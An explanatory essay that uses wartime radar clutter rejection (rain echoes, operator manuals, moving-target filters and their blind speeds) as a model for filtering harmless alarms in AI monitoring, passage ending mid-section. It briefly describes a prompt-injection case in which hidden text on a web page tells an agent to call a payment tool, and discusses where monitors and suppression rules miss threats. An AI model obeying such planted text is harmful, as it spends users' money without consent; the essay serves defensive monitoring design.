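# Radar clutter rejection as a model for filtering harmless alarms in AI monitoring

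## What are radar clutter and harmless alarms in AI monitoring?

Radar clutter consists of echoes from things a radar operator is not looking for, such as rain, waves, land or birds. The target is the object the operator wants to find, usually an aircraft or a ship. Clutter was already a familiar problem in the Second World War, and engineers built filters to remove it from the screen, but some of those filters also removed targets.

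People who monitor AI systems have a comparable problem. A company that runs an AI model for many users keeps logs of what the model does and searches them for signs of attack, misuse or unsafe behaviour. Most of what looks unusual in the logs turns out to be harmless, and a few real threats can go unnoticed among thousands of these benign anomalies. The similarity suggests that radar's methods and mistakes may be useful to people who design AI monitoring. No established literature develops the comparison, so the case for it has to rest on evidence from each field.

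### How a pulsed radar finds range and bearing

A US Navy wartime manual for radar operators, *General Radar Principles*, starts from an echo in a canyon. A person shouts once, keeps quiet and times the echo. Sound covers about 1,100 feet a second, so an echo that returns after four seconds has travelled 4,400 feet, and the canyon wall stands at half that distance. Radar does the same with radio waves. A transmitter sends out a pulse a few millionths of a second long and then falls silent while a receiver listens. The range is

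R = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of radio waves, about 162,000 nautical miles a second, and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. An echo that comes back after 1,000 microseconds has covered 162 nautical miles, which puts the target 81 nautical miles away.

The time between pulses limits a radar's range. In one of the manual's examples, a radar sends 833 pulses a second, which leaves about 1,200 microseconds between pulses. An echo from 100 miles away takes all of that time to return.

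A radar finds a target's bearing with its antenna, which concentrates the pulse into a narrow beam, much as a searchlight does with light. The target lies in the direction the antenna points when the echo is strongest. For an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official American account of the wartime work, so designers pushed towards shorter and shorter waves. A wide beam blurs two neighbouring targets into one echo. It also takes in more of the sea or rain around a target, and echoes from any of it at the target's range arrive at the same time as the target's own.

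Crews read the echoes on a cathode-ray tube, which uses a stream of electrons to draw a spot of light on a screen. On the "A" scope, the spot ran from left to right in time with the pulse and jumped upwards when an echo arrived, making what operators called a blip. The blip's place along the line gave the range, and its height gave the strength of the echo. Operators had to read the bearing from a separate dial, but the A scope showed enough detail for a practised operator to tell a ship from an aircraft by the look of the blip. Faint echoes sometimes appeared on the A scope before any other display.

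The plan position indicator, or PPI, drew a map with the radar's own position at the centre. A line swept outwards in the direction of the antenna and turned with it, and each echo left a bright spot at the right range and bearing. A slow-fading coating on the screen kept the spots visible after the beam had moved on. The PPI showed anything that reflected enough radio energy, including islands, friendly ships and enemy aircraft. The voltage that kept the line dark between echoes determined how much energy was enough. It acted as a threshold, the level a signal or score must exceed to raise an alarm or, in this case, to make a mark. An operator could not see an echo too weak to light the PPI's screen, but could examine a small bump on an A scope.

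### Clutter depends on what the operator wants

The US Navy's *Glossary of Radar Terms* defined clutter as "the obliteration of targets on the screen of a radar indicator" by atmospheric conditions or by other targets, and listed ground, cloud and sea clutter. Engineers now use the word for the unwanted echoes themselves. Under either definition, what counts as clutter depends on what the radar is being used for. Rain is clutter to an air-defence crew but the target for a weather forecaster. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy records short-range weather forecasting among the uses of radar that the US Army Air Forces pioneered in combat. Bomber crews also found their way through cloud by the echoes of shorelines, rivers and cities, the same kind of echoes that can hide a low-flying aircraft from air-defence crews.

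A clutter echo comes from a real object, such as a storm, and the radar measures its distance correctly. Receiver noise, by contrast, is the random electrical flicker that any sensitive receiver produces. A more sensitive receiver would only show more clutter. Nothing in the echo marks it as unwanted, so an engineer has to find a measurable property, such as lack of motion, that clutter usually has and targets usually lack. The filter removes echoes with that property, including those from any targets that share it.

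### The monitoring pipeline and its benign anomalies

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of an AI system that is in at least partial working use. It divides the field into six categories, including whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, and whether it is secure against attack and misuse. The comparison with radar mostly concerns security, where a monitoring pipeline runs from logs of the system's activity through automatic detectors and triage to human review.

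The logs need to record more than questions and answers. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an application built on a large language model into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final answer. They propose recording, among other things, the raw prompts, the documents the application retrieves (with their source and date) and the output of every tool the model calls. In one of their examples, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) summarises a web page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden a sentence on the page claiming that the user has authorised a tip and that the agent should call the payment tool. A log of the user's prompts would not contain that sentence, because the user never typed it.

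Detectors search the logs, some for a known pattern, such as commands in text that should contain only data, and others for departures from normal activity. One detector that Zhang and colleagues describe turns each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculates how far it lies from past harmless queries, and raises an alarm if that score is above a threshold. A detector can also be a language model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *Building safeguards for Claude* how it runs several such classifiers at once, each checking for a particular kind of harm during the conversation.

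In triage, a person or a program makes the first decision about an alarm, which is whether to close it or pass it on to human reviewers. For the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic summarises activity in layers, picks out users whose behaviour looks harmful, and reviews those users before acting against them. However, participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what anyone planned to do with an anomaly after detecting it.

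Many of the alarms that reach human reviewers are harmless, like radar echoes from rain. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors a company's AI agents with two tiers of detectors and sends flagged sessions to human analysts. The analysts labelled 34% of the alarms as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. The middle group came mainly from the company's own security staff, who attack its systems to find weaknesses. Many of the alarms labelled false came from sessions in which an agent was working through a large codebase spread over many files. This report defines a false alarm as one raised when no threat is present, so it counts both groups, which together make up 66% of the total. In the staff's test attacks, however, the detectors correctly identified the technique but had no information showing that the attacker worked for the company.

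*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) makes the more general point that false alarms in working systems are rarely random and tend to come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. Its experiments on simulated activity include a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, each of which changes what counts as normal without an attacker. Whether an anomaly is harmless again depends on the purpose of the monitoring. The surge of traffic after a launch is harmless to the security team, but it may be the most important event of the week for the engineers who keep the servers running.

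### False alarms, misses and the base rate

The opposite error is a miss, where a real threat raises no alarm or someone closes the alarm it raised. The share of real threats that a monitor finds is its recall. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports both errors for an AI agent that investigates security alerts. The agent missed 14 of 475 real threats, a recall of about 97%, and wrongly kept 85 of 319 harmless alerts.

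Those figures look good, and they say little about what a working day would be like, because six in ten of the test alerts were real. The missing quantity is the base rate, the share of all events that are real threats. Write b for the base rate, r for the recall and f for the share of harmless events that the detector wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

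Suppose an AI service handles a million sessions a day and ten of them are real threats, so b is 0.001%. A detector with 90% recall finds nine of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day.

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
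| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

A detector that is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions therefore still gives reviewers more than a hundred false alarms for every real one. Perfect recall would barely improve this ratio, since it would add only one real alarm to the nine. The ratio depends far more on f, and the obvious way to lower f is to raise the threshold, which also lowers recall. If the stricter setting in the second row cut recall to 60%, reviewers would see far fewer false alarms, but the detector would miss four of the ten threats.

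The security researcher Axelsson established this arithmetic for detecting computer intrusions, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats later work on alarm overload as a response to it. The same paper reports measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business explanation. If the agent tested in *SIR-Bench* wrongly kept the same proportion of those explained cases, it would pass on more than 3,000 of them even on the quietest day.

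A third of the alarms in *ADR* were true, but the threats it found were mostly exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which turn up fairly often. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare. Because each kind of threat has its own base rate, a common fault can fill a queue with true alarms while the arithmetic above still applies to a rare attack in the same queue. The share of true alarms also doesn't measure how many threats the detectors missed, because the queue contains only what they flagged.

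### Three ways to hide a threat

Too many harmless alarms can keep reviewers from reaching the real ones. Suppose the reviewers in the example have time for 200 alarms a day. If they get 1,009 in no useful order, they will review fewer than two of the nine real ones on average, even though the detector found all nine. If they get 109, they can review every alarm. The wartime glossary's term "obliteration" describes much the same problem on a radar screen, where the ship's echo arrives but nobody can distinguish it from the sea around it.

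People can also see a threat and explain it away as something expected. A blip in an area of known rain is probably rain, and an alarm from a security tester's account is probably a test. Such explanations are very hard to resist because real threats are so rare. A reviewer who closed all 1,009 alarms unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every threat.

A filter can also remove a threat before anyone sees it. Moving-target indication, a radar technique that subtracts successive echoes to remove stationary objects, also removes an aircraft that appears stationary. Its counterpart in AI monitoring is the suppression rule, which closes or hides a whole class of alarms that someone has judged harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes triage, which acts on the alerts a detection rule produces, from narrowing the rule itself, which is permanent. If an analyst wrongly closes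 one alarm, it stays on record and can be reopened, but a wrongly narrowed rule misses every later event of that kind and leaves no alarm to reopen.

Filters are still attractive because false alarms crowd out so many real ones. Suppose a suppression rule removes nine in ten of the false alarms in the example and, by accident, two of the nine real ones. The reviewers can now get through the whole queue and find seven threats a day instead of fewer than two. But threats that match the rule, which used to have some chance of being reviewed, will now be missed every day until somebody changes the rule.

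## How did wartime operators tell weather from aircraft and ships?

The earliest reported weather echo came from a thunderstorm over the English Channel. On 21 February 1941, a radar at Swanage, on England's south coast, followed the storm for half an hour, out to a range of seven miles. *The History of the First Twenty-Five Years of Radar Meteorology* (Probert-Jones, 2014) dates observational radar meteorology from that day. In wartime Britain, however, radar was secret and was used to find the enemy, so apart from a handful of studies, everyone treated weather on the screen as interference.

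### What rain does to a radar pulse

The Swanage radar worked at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Even before anyone had tested a radar at such short wavelengths, people feared that rain would interfere with the search for enemy aircraft. The General Electric Company at Wembley asked one of its scientists, J. W. Ryde, to investigate. He had to calculate how strong an echo rain would return and how much it would weaken a pulse on its way to a target and back.

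Ryde treated each drop as a sphere of water or ice. Gustav Mie had worked out in 1908 how a sphere scatters waves, but his solution was a long series of complicated terms that depended on the ratio of the sphere's diameter to the wavelength. Nobody yet knew which wavelengths the new radars would use, so Ryde had to cover the whole centimetre band. With his wife's help he simplified the terms, and by mid-1941 he had graphs of both effects.

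For drops much smaller than the wavelength, the theory gives

echo strength ∝ Σ N × D⁶ / λ⁴

where N is the number of drops of diameter D in a given volume of air and λ is the wavelength. The sixth power makes large drops count for far more than small ones. A drop 2 mm across holds as much water as eight 1 mm drops, but its echo is eight times as strong as all of theirs together. That is why a heavy shower shows up clearly while most clouds of fine droplets do not. The fourth power of the wavelength matters as much to a designer. Ryde found that a 1 cm radar might just detect some clouds and fogs, and that the same echoes would be 10,000 times weaker at 10 cm.

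Rain weakens the pulse in proportion to the rate of rainfall, an effect engineers call attenuation. For each millimetre of rain an hour, Ryde calculated a loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre at a wavelength of 1 cm and 0.0004 at 10 cm. (Ten decibels is a factor of ten, and twenty a factor of a hundred.) If rain is falling at 10 mm an hour between a radar and an aircraft 10 km away, the pulse and its echo cross 20 km of rain in total. A 1 cm radar then loses 40 decibels, which leaves one ten-thousandth of the echo it would receive in clear air, while a 10 cm radar loses less than 2% of its echo.

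Secrecy delayed publication of the results until *The attenuation of centimetre radio waves and the echo intensities* (Ryde, 1946). Later measurements agreed with them. Probert-Jones recounts that Browne, a research student, compared radar echoes with the drops he had collected during two Cambridge showers in May 1950. In three comparisons, theory and measurement differed by at most 0.6 decibels, or about 15%. In 1954, Robinson took 51 sets of attenuation readings in 16 storms, and nearly all fell close to Ryde's theoretical line.

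A longer wavelength therefore removes much of the weather clutter before it reaches the receiver, but for an antenna of the same size, the beam is ten times as wide at 10 cm as at 1 cm. Heavy rain still showed at 10 cm, as the Swanage crew had found. Engineers chose the wavelength when they designed a set, and operators had to deal with the remaining clutter.

### What operators looked for in an echo

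The US Navy collected its operators' experience in two manuals, both issued by the United States Fleet. The *Radar Operator's Manual* (August 1944, with changes in 1945 and 1946) was meant for sailors with no technical training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Shipborne Radar* (July 1945) was more technical. The first manual has a section on "pipology", the interpretation of pips, or blips. Its foreword describes this as an art in which nobody should expect perfection. Operators became good at it only after making many estimates and having an observer on deck, who could see the targets, correct them.

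*Operation of Major Types of Radar*, part of the 1944 manual, stated that a skilled operator could identify about 80% of echoes correctly. This figure was a target for trainees, not the result of a trial.

A blip's size was its most obvious feature but one of the least reliable, because it depended on range, which way a ship was facing, the height of the antenna and how well the set was tuned. The range at which a target first appeared was a better guide, although a group of small ships could show up farther away than a single large one.

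An operator could learn more from an echo's shape and edge. On the A scope, a ship made a narrow, tent-shaped blip, and a large formation of aircraft made a long one with many peaks. A rain squall's echo was wide in bearing and thick in range, and its outline was fuzzy because rain has no solid surface to reflect the pulse.

Operators also watched for flutter, the rise and fall of the blip. An echo from a ship or aircraft combines reflections from many surfaces, which strengthen or cancel one another as the target turns. A single aircraft's blip fluttered fast and irregularly. Two aircraft flying together gave a slower, more regular movement, and three or more gave an uneven jigging that never dropped close to zero. Blips from large ships bobbed slowly, those from small boats bobbed violently, and those from land hardly moved except in a rough sea. Operators could follow an aircraft over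 land, where the PPI showed only a solid mass of echoes, by searching the A scope for a bouncing blip among steady ones.

*Capabilities of Radar*, a chapter of the 1945 volume, explains that flutter was almost invisible on the PPI because the beam swept past each target too quickly. To see it, an operator had to stop the antenna for thirty seconds or more and study the A scope, and during that time the radar searched in only one direction. An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers two nautical miles in thirty seconds. The Navy wanted the antenna kept turning, and told operators on some searches to alternate between the two displays, partly to relieve eye strain and monotony.

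Speed took longer to measure but was harder to misread. The operator plotted several positions, allowed for his own ship's movement and worked out the target's course and speed. Anything faster than 80 knots had to be an aircraft. Operators also watched how consistently a blip appeared. One that appeared on the PPI only on every second or third turn of the antenna probably came from something small. One that vanished when ships in the formation shifted slightly might be a pulse that had bounced from one ship to another.

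Finally, operators checked the echo against other evidence, such as the wind, a chart, a second radar or a lookout's report. A friendly aircraft or ship could also identify itself through IFF ("Identification, Friend or Foe"), a device that answered a radio challenge with a coded signal. A missing answer did not prove the target was hostile, since a cloud or buoy would not answer either.

### False contacts

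The Navy required operators to report echoes they believed were false, say that they were probably false, and give their reasons. Because the operator could not remove a contact, an officer who knew more about the situation could still disagree with the label. The equivalent in AI monitoring is a triage note attached to the alarm, instead of a rule that suppresses it.

Sea return, the echo from nearby waves, looked like tall, rough grass that kept shifting. In a very rough sea it extended to 4,000 or 5,000 yards. Sometimes a single heavy wave came in so fast that an operator at first mistook it for a motor torpedo boat.

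Side-lobe echoes came from real ships but appeared in the wrong direction. Every antenna leaks a little energy outside its main beam, in weaker beams called side lobes. A nearby ship reflects some of that energy while the antenna is pointing elsewhere, and the PPI shows the echo in the direction the antenna is pointing. Operators saw a row of spots at the same range, spaced evenly on either side of a brighter one and often covering an arc of 50 to 120 degrees. They could easily recognise this pattern from a single ship, but in a convoy every ship produced its own row, which made it almost impossible to count the ships. Most sets had little trouble with side lobes beyond 5,000 yards.

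Operators could usually recognize clouds and rain by their hazy outline, but a few produced blips as sharp as a ship's. The operator then tracked the contact and compared its course and speed with the wind's. This check could fail because the wind higher up often differs from the wind at the surface. A fire-control radar, built to aim guns, could distinguish weather from a ship by measuring the contact's height, because a contact several thousand feet up could not be a ship.

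Birds gave rapidly fluctuating echoes, and only at short range. Operators could usually identify them by watching for a few minutes, because they flew so differently from aircraft. However, birds are one proposed explanation for the Battle of the Pips in 1943, when American warships fired on radar contacts and found no enemy.

Second-sweep echoes were rarer and more deceptive. They came from targets so distant that the echo returned after the radar had sent its next pulse. The display measured time from the latest pulse, so it showed the target much too close. *Operational Limitations on Radar*, another chapter of the 1945 volume, gives the example of high land 230,000 yards away. A radar sending 800 pulses a second can measure up to 205,000 yards between pulses, so it shows the land at 25,000 yards, well within the range of a possible enemy ship. At 750 pulses a second, the limit rises to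 218,700 yards and the land appears at 11,300 yards. A real ship's displayed range would not have changed, so changing the pulse rate was the best test, although some fire-control sets lost their range calibration when the rate changed.

Gunners once fired for over an hour at a false target produced by radar echoes from distant land. A second radar had shown the target at the same range because the surface-search radar was sending pulses at almost exactly half the rate of the fire-control radars. If one set can measure 200,000 yards between pulses and another 100,000, both will show land at 230,000 yards as a target at 30,000. An air-search radar on a longer wavelength could have measured the true distance, but it did not detect the land, apparently because the layer of air guiding the shorter waves there was too shallow to guide the longer ones. Two detectors in a monitoring pipeline can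 similarly mislead reviewers by agreeing when both depend on the same faulty log.

### Working through an unknown echo

One exercise in *Operation of Major Types of Radar* starts with a contact at 9,000 yards that appears on the PPI only once in every two or three turns of the antenna. Under the manual's procedure, the operator first challenges the contact by IFF or asks whether another ship has already identified it, but there may be no answer.

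The operator then looks at the blip on the A scope, briefly turning the gain down if the top is squared off. The blip is fluttering rapidly, and nobody saw it until it was fairly close. Both suggest a small target, but it could still be a buoy, especially near a coast.

The operator identifies the contact by plotting its movement. After he allows for his own ship's movement, the plot shows the contact making about 35 knots, or nearly 1,200 yards a minute. A buoy cannot move that fast, and an aircraft would almost certainly be faster. The manual identifies the contact as a small, fast boat, probably a PT (patrol torpedo) boat.

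The exercise stops there, but the operator can apply the other tests in the two manuals to the same contact. At 9,000 yards, it lies beyond the usual reach of sea return and side lobes. It is unlikely to be a second-sweep echo from distant land, because such an echo always appears to move more slowly than the ship carrying the radar. If that ship is making 20 knots, a 35-knot contact cannot be a second-sweep echo. A cloud could move at 35 knots in a strong wind, so the operator checks the wind and, if the blip looks at all hazy, gets a height from the fire-control radar. A bird could also fly that fast, but it would be hard to detect at this distance and unlikely to hold a steady course.

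The operator could now report a range, a bearing and a probable PT boat, and give reasons for the identification. No single feature was enough to identify the target, because the flutter also matched a buoy and the speed alone might have matched a cloud. The procedure also took several minutes of one person's attention, during which a boat at 35 knots could have covered more than a third of the distance to the ship.

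### Receiver controls that reduced clutter

Operators could also change what reached the screen. The simplest control was gain, the amplification of the receiver, which worked like the volume knob on a radio. Turning it down removed the "grass" of receiver noise from the A scope and the "snow" from the PPI, and many operators preferred the cleaner picture. *Operational Limitations on Radar* calls this habit "a dangerous practice". An echo weaker than the noise makes the grass slightly taller, which a skilled operator can notice, but only if the gain is high enough for the grass to show.

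In tests with a small target, the Navy's SF surface-search radar kept about 95% of its performance when the gain was turned down until the grass (receiver noise) stood only an eighth of an inch high. Below that setting, performance fell very sharply. As the operator lowered the gain, the screen would have looked cleaner and large ships would still have shown up well, so he had little to warn him that small ones had disappeared. For the same reason, operators searching for periscopes had to leave some sea return on the screen, because if the waves did not show, a periscope would not show either.

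Low gain also conflicted with the search for distant ships, which needed high gain. But a ship keeping position in a formation needed low gain so that sea return did not hide its neighbours. Sensitivity-time control (STC) largely resolved this conflict by holding the gain down after every pulse while echoes arrived from the first few thousand yards, then restoring it for the rest of the sweep.

Two other circuits used the length of an echo. With a one-microsecond pulse, a small target returns an echo about one microsecond long, while a belt of rain five miles deep returns one of about 60 microseconds. Instantaneous automatic volume control (IAVC) lowered the gain during a long echo, so the echo no longer filled the screen. Fast time constant (FTC) coupling let through the sudden start of an echo and blocked most of the steady part that followed. Engineers had originally designed both circuits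 to counter enemy jamming.

Photographs of an experimental PPI in the same chapter show the effect of the two circuits. Without them, sea return covers almost the whole screen and the land appears as a solid mass. IAVC thins the sea return and begins to break up the land. Adding FTC reduces the sea return much further and separates the land into many distinct blips. An operator would then have a fair chance of spotting an aircraft crossing the land, though this would still be difficult.

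The manual spells out what low gain could cost. The losses listed for the other three controls follow from the way they worked.

| Control | Echoes it weakened | Wanted signals it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | All echoes | Periscopes, life rafts, buoys, distant aircraft |
| STC | Sea return and side-lobe echoes close to the ship | A periscope or small boat at close range |
| IAVC | Long echoes from sea, land and cloud | A weak target inside a long echo or just behind it |
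| FTC | The steady part of any long echo | Most of the echo from a large formation of aircraft, or a solid coastline needed for navigation |

IAVC and FTC relied on clutter producing long echoes and targets producing short ones, so they were much less suited to fifty aircraft spread over several miles than to a single aircraft. The edge of a large formation would still show, but an operator who judged the formation's size from the length of its echo could underestimate the raid.

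### How weather echoes became data

The long echoes that these circuits suppressed were the useful part of the picture for a forecaster. In 1944 a Royal Navy officer, Lieutenant-Commander Ross, began collecting them from powerful 10 cm coastal radars around Orkney, in the north of Scotland. On 10 October he followed a belt of rain along a cold front as it came in from the west. The belt grew from about seven miles deep at 12:15 to between 20 and 30 miles deep by 5:30. Probert-Jones reports that this growth could be explained by the front strengthening as a second disturbance developed to the south.

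Ross wanted forecasters to compare radar pictures with their ordinary weather charts, and proposed a network of radars at major airports to track storms within about a hundred miles. He had also noticed that fog and layers of cloud sometimes returned echoes, although their droplets should have been too small to detect. He suggested that a sharp change in temperature and humidity caused these echoes, and researchers confirmed this several years later. An operator looking for ships would have had no reason to investigate such an echo once he had decided it was not a ship.

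The US Army Air Forces were by then developing a regular service based on weather echoes, and in August 1945 they issued a manual called *Radar Storm Detection*. One of its illustrations, in the photograph library of the US weather agency NOAA (2018), compares the fixed echoes around an early-warning radar with rain echoes out to 150 miles. Operators using radar to detect storms were looking for rain, but echoes from nearby hills and buildings were still clutter to them.

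Weather observers also had to learn to interpret radar echoes. In the AAF Weather Service's *Weather Service Bulletin* (1945), Lieutenant George Austin described three common patterns. A sharp cold front or squall line produced a line of echoes across the PPI, while separate thunderstorms produced irregularly scattered ones. Steady rain from a thick layer of cloud made a bright patch around the centre that looked like a storm directly overhead, though the rain might cover the whole area, with only the nearest part returning an echo strong enough to show. Austin added that an empty screen reliably ruled out thunderstorms and heavy showers within the radar's effective range, but not fog or low cloud, which the sets in use could not ordinarily detect.

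The bulletin's main example comes from Alabama and is dated 28 April 1944. The radar observer at Maxwell Field saw a line of strong echoes 48 miles away, approaching at 50 miles an hour, and the station telephoned a warning to three army airfields. At Tuskegee, people on the ground saw only harmless clouds, and the wind was below five miles an hour. The staff stopped flying anyway and cleared the aircraft from the ramps in the hour before the storm arrived.

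Nearby Moton Field carried on as usual because of a miscommunication. The storm severely damaged 27 aircraft there and injured 13 people. A network of civilian observers assigned to report severe storms had sent no report because the storm had not looked strong enough from where they stood. The radar detected the storm first that afternoon, so Tuskegee would have dismissed a correct alarm if it had required a visual sighting before trusting the radar. Comparing an echo with other sources works only when those sources can detect the threat.

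After the war, the US Weather Bureau converted airborne radars from the Navy into storm-detection stations, and had four working by September 1947. According to NOAA's *Radar Detection* (1947), an article for the Bureau's staff, the stations took observations every two hours even when the charts showed fair weather, in case something was developing between the places where people were watching the sky.

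## How does a moving-target filter work, and what does it remove by mistake?

To tell whether an echo was moving, a wartime radar operator had to plot it for several minutes, or stop the antenna and watch for the blip to flutter. Moving-target indication (MTI) uses a circuit to check every echo while the antenna keeps turning. The circuit subtracts the echoes of each pulse from those of the pulse before. A hill returns the same echo both times, so its echoes cancel, but an aircraft's echo has usually changed, and the difference appears on the screen.

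The Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the war, described the method in detail in *Moving-Target Indication*, a chapter of *Radar System Engineering* (1947), edited by Louis Ridenour.

### Doppler shift and the delay line

A target's motion towards or away from the radar changes the frequency of its echo. The size of this Doppler shift is

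f_d = 2v / λ

where λ is the wavelength and v is the radial speed, the rate at which the target's distance from the radar changes. The 2 is there because the motion alters both the outward and the return path. At a wavelength of 9.2 cm, an aircraft closing at 100 mph adds fewer than 1,000 cycles a second to a wave of more than three billion. A pulse lasting a millionth of a second is far too short to reveal such a small change, so the radar has to compare one pulse with the next.

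A moving-target filter compares the phase of successive echoes, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. An oscillator inside the radar matches its phase to each transmitted pulse and keeps running as a reference. The receiver combines the returning echo with this reference, and the level of the resulting signal depends on the phase difference between them. A hill produces the same level every time. If an aircraft's distance from the radar changes by a quarter of a wavelength between pulses, the round trip changes by half a wavelength and the signal can swing from a peak to a trough.

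To subtract one set of echoes from the next, the radar has to store the first set for exactly one pulse interval. Engineers stored the echoes as sound waves in a tube of mercury. A quartz crystal at one end turned the electrical signal into a vibration, and a crystal at the other end turned it back. By the chapter's formula, sound takes 1,000 microseconds to cross about 57 inches of mercury. One design folded the path into four short tubes to save space.

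For the subtraction to work, the delayed and undelayed signals had to match to 1% in amplitude, and the pulse interval had to match the delay to a small fraction of a pulse length. A temperature change of one degree Celsius altered a 1,000-microsecond delay by about 0.3 microseconds, a large part of a one-microsecond pulse. If a separate timer set the pulse interval, someone had to readjust the set every ten minutes to an hour. Engineers therefore used a mercury delay line to time the pulses. A signal passing through the same line, or through a second one in the same box, triggered the next transmission.

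Temperature remained a problem for years. Clark (2000), in *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection*, recalls that engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s could cancel stationary echoes sharply with mercury but struggled to keep them cancelled. They eventually replaced the mercury with a slab of fused quartz, which consistently weakened stationary echoes by 37 decibels.

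### How much of this was ready during the war

Naval radars appear to have made very little use of moving-target filters by early 1945. Page (1945), in *A Study of Radar Anti-Clutter Devices for Naval Use*, surveyed the field for the US Naval Research Laboratory in March 1945, two months before the war in Europe ended. Laboratories in Britain and the United States had made delay-line cancellation work, and three American laboratories had experimental radars that could pick out moving targets by their Doppler shift. Page thought the mercury line was practical for service, but was still urging the Navy to start converting its air-search radars. For the immediate future, ships would have to depend on radars with finer resolution, which reduced the area that clutter covered.

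Neither Page nor the 1947 chapter mentions a delay-line filter being used in combat. The chapter is based on experience up to 1946 and still describes some components as unproven in the field.

A simpler Doppler method came closer to being used. When an aircraft flies over land, its echo combines with the ground's, and the strength of the combined echo rises and falls at the Doppler frequency. An operator could select a short stretch of range and listen for the resulting note. The Naval Research Laboratory tried this on two gun-aiming radars, the Mark 4 and Mark 12. The testers could follow aircraft that the A scope could not show, both through ground clutter and through clouds of "window" (reflecting strips dropped to confuse radar).

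This method used the clutter as its reference, so an aircraft in clear air produced no note. It also covered only one small area at a time. Page considered it useful for aiming guns but poor for searching the sky.

### The response and the blind speeds

The delay-line filter's main weakness follows from a short calculation. Suppose the aircraft's signal has amplitude a. At one pulse its height is

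y₁ = a cos(2πf_d t)

and at the next pulse, a time T later, it is

y₂ = a cos(2πf_d (t + T))

Subtracting the second from the first gives

y₁ − y₂ = 2a sin(πf_d T) × sin(2πf_d (t + T/2))

The last factor only makes the difference rise and fall with time. The factor sin(πf_d T) sets its size. Since f_d is 2v/λ, and T is one divided by the pulse rate f,

response ∝ |sin(πv / v₁)|, where v₁ = λ × f / 2

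The response is zero when the target is still, as intended. It is also zero at the blind speeds, where v equals v₁, 2v₁, 3v₁ and so on. At the first blind speed, the target moves half a wavelength between pulses, so the round trip changes by one wavelength and the echo comes back in the same phase as before. The filter cannot distinguish this target from a still one.

The chapter works through a radar with a wavelength of 9.2 cm that sends 2,000 pulses a second. Its first blind speed is 206 mph, well inside the range of 100 to 400 mph that the chapter assumes for aircraft. The formula gives these responses:

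| Radial speed | Amplitude, as a share of the maximum | Loss in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 0 | total |
| 30 mph | 44% | 7 |
| 103 mph | 100% | 0 |
| 200 mph | 9% | 21 |
| 206 mph | 0 | total |
| 236 mph | 44% | 7 |
| 309 mph | 100% | 0 |

The filter weakens the echo from a storm blowing towards the radar at 30 mph by only 7 decibels, which leaves a fifth of its power, but it completely removes the echo from an aircraft closing at 206 mph. If the aircraft flies straight at the radar, its radial speed stays the same, so it stays hidden on every turn of the antenna.

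The width of the gap depends on the strength of the echo. If an aircraft's signal, at the best speed, has ten times the smallest amplitude the radar can detect, the aircraft disappears within about 7 mph of each blind speed and is visible at 94% of all radial speeds. If the signal has only 1.4 times that minimum, the aircraft disappears within about 51 mph of each blind speed and is visible at only half of all radial speeds. Small and distant aircraft return weaker echoes, so the filter hides them over a wider range of speeds.

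*Moving-Target Indication* concludes that the choice of blind speeds is usually "of no particular consequence". For aircraft flying at many speeds in all directions, it estimates an average loss of about 3 decibels, and notes that the receiver's phase detector may recover even that by reducing noise. Page had already rejected a similar argument, that the gaps were harmless because a designer could make them very narrow. Clutter moves, and a ship carrying the radar may add up to 35 knots to the clutter's apparent speed, so the filter has to weaken all echoes with apparent speeds up to about 35 knots. Because the filter's response repeats, it also weakens echoes within 35 knots of each blind speed, which makes each gap 70 knots wide.

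An average over random aircraft is a sensible way to compare two designs, but it is less useful to a crew under attack, who care about the particular aircraft coming towards them. An average loss of 3 decibels can include an aircraft whose signal the filter removes completely. Similarly, an AI monitor can have high overall recall and still miss every case of one kind of attack.

A higher pulse rate moves the first blind speed up, but it also lowers the radar's range limit, R = c/(2f), so

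R × v₁ = cλ / 4

The pulse rate cancels out, so at a given wavelength a designer can double the first blind speed only by halving the range. The chapter's radar measures out to about 40 nautical miles. Raising its first blind speed to 900 mph would take about 8,700 pulses a second and cut that range to about nine nautical miles.

Page preferred a longer wavelength. At 75 cm and 600 pulses a second, the first blind speed is about 500 mph and the range limit is 135 nautical miles. The response peaks at 250 mph and falls to half its maximum amplitude at 83 and 417 mph. The longer wavelength also widens the beam. Later radars varied the pulse rate instead, so that targets hidden at one rate would be visible at another.

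### Aircraft that cross the beam

A moving-target filter removes the echo from an aircraft whose distance from the radar isn't changing, whatever the pulse rate. An aircraft flying at speed V, at an angle θ to the line between it and the radar, has a radial speed of V cos θ. At 90 degrees this is zero, however fast the aircraft is flying.

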